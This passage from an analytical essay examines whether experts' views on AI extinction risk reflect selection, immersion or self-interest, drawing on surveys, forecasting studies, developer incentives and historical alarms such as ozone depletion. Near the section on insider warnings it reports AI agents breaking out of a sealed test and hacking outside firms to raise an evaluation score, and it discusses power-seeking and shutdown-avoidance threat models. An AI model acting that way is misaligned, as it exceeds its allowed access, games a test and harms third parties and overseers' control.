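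Field's survey also included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. In one passage, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained why AI systems might not do what people want. Another was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction.

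People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, above about 0.8 standard deviations. So a few pages probably don't transform experts' views, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect.

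Some participants disputed what they read. One objected that the passage extrapolated from a graph, and pointed out that the same reasoning about shrinking transistors would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. An expert who reads for five minutes has plenty of time to think of objections but can't hear replies to them.

Vael Gates gave researchers much longer to think, in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Random selection should have kept out most people who volunteer because they are already interested in AI risk, though the researchers could still decline.

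Gates presented the main arguments and asked whether they were valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called this argument valid, including 30 who had not heard of AI alignment before. Evidently many researchers can accept a central argument for AI risk without having belonged to a community that believes it. Some of those who accepted the argument may still have thought a catastrophe unlikely.

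Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. The follow-up would have come before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the publicity that followed would not have influenced the answers. However, the question didn't cover the direction or size of the change in beliefs, so a researcher who had become more certain that the worry was confused could also have answered yes. There was also no comparison group, and some researchers may have answered yes to be polite to an interviewer they had liked.

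A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), recorded people's actual estimates before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spent the next 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 they could match across the two surveys.

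The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
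| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if people were learning the arguments, since hearing a familiar argument again gives someone no reason to change her mind. It also fits group polarization, which should slow down in the same way. The drop among the experts came from two people, so it could easily be chance.

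Before the talk, people who knew the subject well did not give noticeably higher estimates than those who knew little. This is weak evidence against the idea that studying AI risk makes people more worried, because everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who do that are probably much more worried than newcomers in general, so the comparison would miss an effect of study even if there were one.

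The audience's later answers may also overstate its change of mind. People answered immediately after the event, nobody asked them again a month later, and a speaker who wanted to persuade them helped run the study. Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high. Even if the measured rise is accurate, the effect is modest. Going from 50% to 62% multiplies the odds by 1.6, whereas the AI experts' odds in the 2022 tournament were about eight times the superforecasters'.

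### Weeks of paid study

After superforecasters and experts failed to converge in that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive approach, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

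The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

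In odds, the gap shrank from a factor of about 330 to about 210, which is still very large. Not all of that change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group of people who didn't take part, which would have shown how much the news mattered.

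If the original gap existed because the concerned participants knew more, 80 hours of study should have moved the sceptics much closer to them. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the sceptics were already unusually resistant to these arguments. A machine-learning researcher with no firm view might have moved much further.

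Scholars often keep their views in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many ended up with a more refined version of their original theory. So the stubbornness on both sides may have little to do with AI.

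The two groups' forecasts on some other questions were closer than their headline figures. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The organisers also asked about bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median probability of such an outcome was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

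The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mostly about how soon AI's effects would come and how bad they would get. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group also thought AI systems were more likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, and had less faith in society's ability to respond. Some sceptics doubted that even a very capable AI could kill everyone.

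These disagreements stemmed from different ideas about how to make predictions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, so reading more of them about AI risk would do little to persuade them.

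Real-world evidence might do more. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points, because the sceptics thought such a finding so unlikely.

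Another informative question was whether participants' peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which would be sensible. The reason could also be conformity, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the finding suggests that both sceptics' and concerned people's beliefs about AI risk depend partly on what their peers believe.

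The definition of catastrophe also made the groups look further apart than they might have on a broader question. It covered only human extinction and an almost permanent collapse of the population or economy. A future in which AI took control but left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not count, although many safety researchers would call it a catastrophe. The sceptics didn't necessarily think the danger was unimportant. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

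The superforecasters who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's case for worrying about power-seeking AI were closer to the ideal of informed outsiders. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report that broke the danger into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. With Open Philanthropy's funding, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters study the report and give their own probabilities. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other's views, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

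| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
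| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives about 5%, which was his overall estimate. Multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 0.2%, though their overall estimate was 1%. This difference is a reason to be careful with estimates built from many steps, because people may give each step a cautious number without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

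The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought the technology was more likely to arrive and harder to make safe, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. Like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, they disagreed with a worried expert more about AI's effects on the world than about its capabilities. Part of the difference over the final step is ethical. Whether permanently losing power to AI counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what makes the future valuable, and superforecasters have no special record on that question.

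Nobody seems to have recorded what these superforecasters believed before they read the report, so the exercise doesn't show that it changed their minds. After reading its careful version of the argument, these forecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, put the risk at 1% by 2070. That was about a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate, but they didn't dismiss the risk. They also estimated that if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 would be 6%.

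Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and hardly changed his view either. He said the written arguments had not persuaded him and that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But their estimates, along with other evidence, did make him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### Famous changes of mind

The best-known changes of mind, those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, happened outside any study. Both spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI and became openly alarmed only in 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely, and said he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio began to warn about the danger after the release of ChatGPT, and has said he had earlier found it more comfortable to look away.

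Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio went into AI because it frightened him, so selection at entry can't explain their worry. Most of their colleagues were trying to make AI more capable, so immersion in the field should have made the two men calmer, if it had any effect. The new AI systems of those years are a more natural explanation. But even very similar expertise doesn't settle the question. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, saw the same systems and considers the risk close to zero.

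Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 while evaluating charities at GiveWell, but by 2016 he was writing that he had come to see AI risk as far more important than he used to. He had examined the subject as an outsider whose job was to compare causes, so it seems that studying it changed his mind. In the same 2016 piece, though, he wrote that he had also come to think much better of the effective altruism community. His respect for its members may have grown because they had been right about AI, or it may have made their views on AI more convincing to him, and even he may find it hard to tell which.

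Studying AI risk can also make people less convinced of it. Ben Garfinkel, who researched AI policy at Oxford, examined the classic arguments for AI catastrophe and argued in 2018 and 2020 that they had serious gaps. He stayed in the field because he still thought the subject was important. People who reach the same conclusion and leave are harder to find, because they may take jobs in other areas of machine learning, where nobody has reason to ask for their views on extinction.

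These stories are memorable partly because the change is so unexpected, which also makes them a poor sample. Newspapers around the world report it when one of the inventors of modern AI says the technology might kill everyone, but not when a professor reads the same arguments and isn't persuaded. Suppose that in one year 20 AI researchers become much more worried and 40 become much less worried. If journalists cover half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, the public hears about ten people who became more worried and two who became less worried, even though twice as many became less worried.

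The numbers are invented, and the true ratio could just as well favour the alarmed. To measure it, someone would have to choose a list of researchers in advance, survey them, and survey all of them again later. Stories of conversion can't show which way people usually move, though a striking one is still a good reason to read the convert's arguments.

### What a better study would look like

Training programmes in AI safety could test fairly cheaply whether studying AI risk makes people more worried. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could record every applicant's estimate of the risk, then offer the places by lottery. Researchers would question all the applicants each year for five or ten years, including those who lost the lottery and those who later quit. News about AI, such as a release like GPT-4, would reach both winners and losers, so the difference between their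 estimates would show the effect of the programme and the career that followed.

The study would need only about 63 people in each group, if none dropped out, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in people's log-odds. Because the applicants would already be interested in AI safety, the result would apply to the people whose views are in dispute but not to the public.

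A simple lottery would not separate the effects of learning and immersion, because the winners would gain both knowledge and new colleagues. Separating them would require a third group, also chosen by lottery, that received the same money and reading list but worked in ordinary university departments away from other safety researchers. If this group became just as worried as the people inside the community, influence from other safety researchers would be an unlikely explanation.

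## Are the people who build AI biased the other way?

People who build AI are probably biased the other way, though not by much, judging by existing surveys. Experts at private companies are a little more hopeful about AI than experts at universities, and they trust AI companies much more. Yet many developers say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and some founded their companies because they were worried about this. Their judgement is most suspect on whether building AI themselves makes the world safer.

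### Pay, self-respect and who takes the job

Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to take a job making it more capable. People who take such a job gain reasons to think well of it. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and "decamillionaires". Their self-respect is also at stake, since few people want to conclude that their life's work was a mistake.

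An engineer who owns shares in her company has a financial reason to say that AI is safe, whatever she believes. Self-respect gives her a reason to believe it, since she would otherwise feel uneasy about her work. An anonymous survey can remove the financial reason to misstate her views, but not the effect of self-respect on the views themselves.

Selection at entry has less effect on the average belief of people who build AI than on that of safety researchers, because excluding a small minority changes an average much less than recruiting only from that minority. In the invented population used earlier, about 11.5% of people put the danger above 10%. If all of them refuse to build AI and everyone else is equally willing, the average belief among potential developers falls from 1.8% to 1.3%, which lowers the odds by a factor of 1.4. If safety researchers come only from that 11.5%, their odds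 are about 13 times the population's.

A stricter rule has more effect, as in the earlier example of an industry that people join only if they put the danger below 1%. But a rule that strict seems unlikely, because good pay attracts people who have never thought about the danger. If developers underrate the risk by a large factor, much of the error probably arises after they take the job.

### How a comfortable belief can pay

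The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described how that could happen in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they adopt it. As FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) summarises the result, higher wages attract workers to a hazardous job, and the workers come to believe it is safe and then don't buy safety equipment.

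Suppose a worker has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $200,000, an expected loss of $2,000. Next year a device that prevents the accident will go on sale for $1,500, so buying it would leave her $500 better off. But she will buy it only if she still thinks the chance of an accident is at least 0.75%. Living with that fear for a year feels as bad to her as losing $900. If she persuades herself that the job is safe, she avoids $900 of fear and gives up the $500 gain from buying the device.

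In this simplified version, the comforting belief pays whenever

cost of fear > expected loss − cost of the precaution.

If the device cost $600, it would leave her $1,400 better off, and she would do better to stay afraid and buy it. The argument only works if beliefs last, because otherwise she could relax for a year and become realistic on the day the device went on sale.

The idea that workers choose to ignore danger is odd, because they would first have to know the real danger. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, describes such workers as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational. It is more believable that people glimpse something unpleasant and stop looking. Evidence from ordinary workplaces also counts against complete denial. In *Employment Hazards* (1979), the economist Kip Viscusi found that workers in industries with more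 injuries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. This finding may not apply to people who build AI, because factory workers see their colleagues get hurt, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

A realistic belief about AI risk may have very little practical value for an AI developer. Suppose that leaving her job would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If she cares only about her own life, that reduction is negligible compared with her salary, so even slight discomfort about the risk is reason enough to believe that AI is safe. If she cares equally about all eight billion people alive, leaving would save 800 lives on average, so being right about the risk matters a great deal. The model therefore predicts the most denial among people who feel they can't make a difference, and less among those who can act on their worries.

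It also predicts that developers start with ordinary views and become calmer after they join, which would be an immersion effect.

### What AI experts told Pew

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of AI experts with the public. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts for it between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. About 66% worked at universities and 21% at private companies.

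| Answer | US public | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 55% | 63% |
| AI will be bad for the US over 20 years | 35% | 17% | 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 75% | 80% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 39% |
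| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 56% | 48% |

Experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public wherever they worked, so a company salary can't be the main reason. Knowledge may account for some of the difference. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and experts who had used one were about twice as likely as public users to find it very helpful. Experts also had less to fear for themselves. 25% of them were very worried about job losses from AI, compared with 56% of the public.

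The experts were as worried as the public about biased decisions by AI (55% of each group) and slightly more worried about inaccurate information (70% of experts and 66% of the public). Most experts feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. These answers don't fit well with the idea that people who work on AI can't see its faults.

Company and university experts differ by only eight points on AI's effect on the country. With about 210 company experts and 670 university experts, chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large. The 21-point gap in confidence in companies is far too big for chance to explain, and it appears on the question that bears most directly on company employees' self-respect. University experts distrusted companies about as much as the public did. Company experts may be protecting their self-respect, or they may have seen precautions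 that outsiders haven't. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities, and Pew may have reached more of them because it drew some of its experts from conferences on AI ethics and fairness.

The experts' gender mattered more than their employer. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. If companies employ a larger share of men than universities do, gender accounts for part of the gap between company and university experts. The shortage of women can't explain the experts' optimism, because even with equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have been positive, nearly three times the public's figure.

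There is no sign here that experts become more enthusiastic about AI over their careers. Among experts under 30, 57% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 56% of those aged 30 to 44 and 54% of those over 44. The oldest group was less likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, but also slightly less likely to be mainly excited. However, age is only a rough guide to experience, and pessimists may have left the field.

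Only 12% of the experts Pew tried to survey answered. The questions in the table also concern daily life and the next twenty years, and someone can expect AI to help the country over that period and still fear what comes later. Field asked more directly about catastrophe in a much smaller survey, and people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, AI company staff didn't differ systematically from the other experts. Together, these surveys suggest that company staff lean modestly towards optimism, though most of the people questioned don't build the most advanced systems.

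### How Bengio looked the other way

Yoshua Bengio has described how he set the danger aside as an AI researcher. In 2019 he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of advanced AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he understood the argument but hadn't taken in what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

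He also had arguments for staying calm. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed too poorly to feel threatening. He expected AI to bring society great benefits long before it posed any danger. Future systems would probably work differently, so it seemed hard to design protections in advance.

When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 seemed to him to reason even better. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He found this conclusion painful, because most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. He told Time it was like learning you had been building a bomb after thinking you had acted well all your life.

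This fits the softer version of Akerlof and Dickens's model, but it doesn't prove that motive shaped his earlier view. Many people with no stake in AI also thought human-level systems were far off, and before 2023 that was a reasonable position. His failure to ask what Russell's reasoning meant for his own research, even though he accepted it, is better evidence of motive. But a few months of new evidence changed his mind, so any motive seems only to have delayed the change.

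Bengio is also describing his earlier views after changing his mind, and people who do that may mistake their past honest doubt for blindness. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation of his present alarm. But he is now one of the best-known voices on AI safety, which would make changing his mind again hard too. He accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking.

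### Builders who are already worried

Some founders of the leading AI companies were alarmed about AI before they had anything to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the LessWrong user XiXiDu that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

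Some AI companies attract people who take the danger seriously, so part of the selection that raises risk estimates among safety researchers also operates inside these companies. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still join if she believes that somebody will build it anyway and that it's better if her company gets there first. Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in a private email in May 2015, which later came out in a lawsuit. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

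Believing that their own company reduces the risk from AI relieves developers' discomfort as well as denial does, and it lets them admit that the danger is large. The belief may be true, but it depends on judgements that someone who has taken the job has a motive to get wrong, such as how careful her colleagues are compared with their rivals, and whether one more competitor makes everyone hurry. Asking developers for their p(doom) would not reveal this bias. It would be better to ask them how much the risk would rise or fall if their own company closed tomorrow, and to ask outsiders the same question about that company.

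The clearest public sign of worry inside the companies came on July 28, 2026, when employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building the most advanced models. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

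The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the letter as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). This was a smaller request than a slowdown. OpenAI welcomed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

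A recent security breach may have encouraged people to sign. A week earlier, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test and hacked at least two other firms, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Employees who signed because of the breach were responding to evidence, regardless of why they first took their jobs.

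The letter can't show what a typical developer thinks, because it gives the number of people who signed but not the number who could have signed. Signing would also have been riskier for someone at a firm whose leaders opposed the letter than for an Anthropic employee, who was agreeing with the head of her company.

### Are insiders' warnings self-serving?

Some people see a warning from a developer as a statement against interest, because talk of catastrophe invites regulation and may frighten customers. Thirteen current and former employees, mostly of OpenAI, started from this premise in an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked for protection for staff who speak out. A warning supports this reading best when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused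 to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them away.

Others think the warnings are advertising. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that companies selling AI want people to be afraid of it, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat predictions of doom and promises of paradise as two forms of the same hype. If they are right, we would expect executives to be calmer in private than in public, and to stop giving warnings once those warnings reduce sales.

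The early record fits the publicity explanation poorly. Legg had no product to advertise in 2011, and Altman's email to Musk was private, although Altman wanted Musk's support and knew he was worried about AI. OpenAI respondents to the 2021 survey, whose median estimate was 26%, also gained no publicity for themselves by answering. But a company could still publicize its engineers' sincere fears because they make its product sound impressive.

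A third group sees the warnings as an attempt to get regulation that hurts competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture the regulators. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of the same thing.

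If a company supported rules for its rivals but resisted rules for itself, that would be evidence for this reading. OpenAI's record gives the reading some support. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a licensing system for powerful AI, and the following month journalists reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. A worried company might still oppose a particular law because it thought the law was badly designed, but a self-interested company would be expected to act this way.

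Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether commercial interests shape its policy positions. In 2025 it endorsed a California safety law whose heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, which makes the law an unlikely way to hurt small competitors. However, the law mostly required things that Anthropic already did. In 2026 Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei also warned about authoritarian governments and biological attacks when he called for the crackdown, and that Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's business, but someone who sincerely feared the spread of dangerous models would also want one.

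The 2026 letter fits the competitor reading poorly. Its signatories included staff at small firms such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, which heavy regulation would probably hurt most. But they asked only for tools that governments might use one day, so signing didn't commit anyone to giving anything up. A company slowing down while its rivals carried on would be much better evidence of sincerity. Altman said that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which must have been expensive. However, a company whose agents have just broken into other businesses also has legal reasons to stop.

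### The critics have interests too

The people who accuse developers of self-interest often have interests of their own. LeCun's employer released its models for anyone to download, so rules against open models would have hurt it. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks made his career in venture capital. Bender and Hanna have no such investments that would explain their view. But they have built a public reputation on the claim that AI is oversold, and they would suffer for changing their minds, much as Bengio did.

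Sceptics of AI risk are also a selected group. Editors looking for a sceptic call people already known for scepticism, and a sceptic who becomes alarmed about extinction stops counting as one. Sceptics also spend their time among colleagues who find the idea absurd, so repetition and group discussion can influence them just as they can influence safety researchers. Akerlof and Dickens's mechanism applies too, because disbelieving in a catastrophe is comfortable and has no downside for someone who could hardly prevent it.

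Critics can speak against an AI company's interests without predicting catastrophe, and some have suffered professionally for it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who considers talk of extinction a distraction from present harms, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

Readers can judge critics by whether they respond to evidence that bears on their argument, even though motives can't settle who is right. Critics who dismissed the danger because they thought AI systems were too incompetent to do serious harm should have become more worried when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Critics who think companies exaggerate extinction risk to distract from present harms have less reason to change their minds, because a real break-in by today's systems is one of those harms.

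## How often have alarmed experts in other fields been right?

Alarmed experts in other fields have been right about some dangers and badly wrong about others, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often they are right. Two teams have tried to count, and one found hardly any false alarms while the other found only false alarms. Among seven well-known cases, from ozone depletion to the Year 2000 computer problem, experts who came across a danger in the course of other work did slightly better than experts who were already worried, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck.

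### How to score a warning

To score a warning fairly, we need to know what danger the experts described, when they expected it and who they were. A warning is correct if the danger arrives, and false if the danger fails to arrive even though people did little to stop it. In other cases, people avert the danger by acting in time, or the outcome is unresolved because the date hasn't come or specialists still dispute the evidence.

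Averted dangers are the hardest to score, because afterwards they look just like false alarms. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms and are right about 40 of them, or 40%. Governments act in time on 30 of the 40, so only 10 disasters happen, and someone who counts disasters concludes that experts are right 10% of the time. Suppose also that 50 of the 60 false alarms were minor, and that everyone ignored them, so they left behind no laws, books or angry opponents. A historian who recognises all 40 real dangers but has never heard of those 50 false alarms will count 40 real dangers among 50 alarms and conclude that experts are right 80% of the time.

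An averted danger sometimes leaves evidence that a false alarm doesn't. Some of the damage may occur before the precautions take effect, or in places that took none. If people drop the precautions and still come to no harm, the danger was probably never there.

A warning with no date can come true but can never be proved false. A warning that gives a 30% probability is compatible with either outcome, so only a large set of such warnings can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

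Predictions of human extinction can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Every such prediction whose date has passed has failed, but any surviving record could contain only failures. The long list of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though it does show that people can be very sure, for bad reasons, that the world will end.

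### Ozone depletion

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threaten the ozone layer, did not set out to find a danger. When Molina joined Rowland's laboratory in California in 1973, Rowland offered him a list of research projects. In *Mario J. Molina*, Molina recalls choosing the one about CFCs, industrial gases then thought to have no significant effect on the environment. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Mario Molina*, Rowland had become curious about CFCs after hearing that the British scientist James Lovelock had found one of them in the air of both hemispheres. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that these gases posed no conceivable hazard.

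Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, when Rowland's wife asked how the research was going, he answered that it was going very well but that he thought it meant "the end of the world". His alarm came from the finding, so selection can't explain it.

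Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, and soon predicted that the world would eventually lose 7–13% of its ozone if factories kept making CFCs at the same rate. They spent the next two decades warning people and were often ignored, according to the Science History Institute's *Mario Molina*. Official American estimates of the eventual loss rose to about 16% in 1979 and then fell to 2–4% in 1984, which made the first warnings look exaggerated. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by about 40%. Nobody had predicted this, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

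Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) uses a computer model to simulate a world without that agreement. Two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065, Borenstein (2009) reported for the Associated Press in *Ozone recovery*. In the model, ozone in one layer above the tropics stays level until about 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058 (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009). Someone in that world who checked that layer in 2050 could have concluded that the warning was false.

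No one can check a model of what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone hole over Antarctica appeared before any treaty, and measurements have confirmed the chemistry, so part of the warning came true and action prevented the rest. The experts did misjudge the politics. Richard Stolarski, one of the study's authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the protocol to work as well as it has.

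### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were warning about their own experiments. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules.

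None of these scientists had gone into biology to prevent a laboratory plague, and the rules would slow down their own research. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for tumours or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. They gave no date or probability, and wrote only that some of the new molecules might be hazardous.

The US National Institutes of Health imposed strict rules on recombinant DNA experiments in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1979. Biologists have since done a vast number of such experiments under light rules without causing any known epidemic, so this looks like a false alarm about everyday experiments rather than a danger that the Asilomar conference averted. The conference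 left biological weapons off its agenda, and that danger remains unresolved.

The biologists weren't unreasonable to worry in 1974, since nobody yet had the evidence that later reassured them. But they were mostly wrong, even though they hadn't entered the field out of fear and didn't stand to gain from restrictions.

### Population and famine

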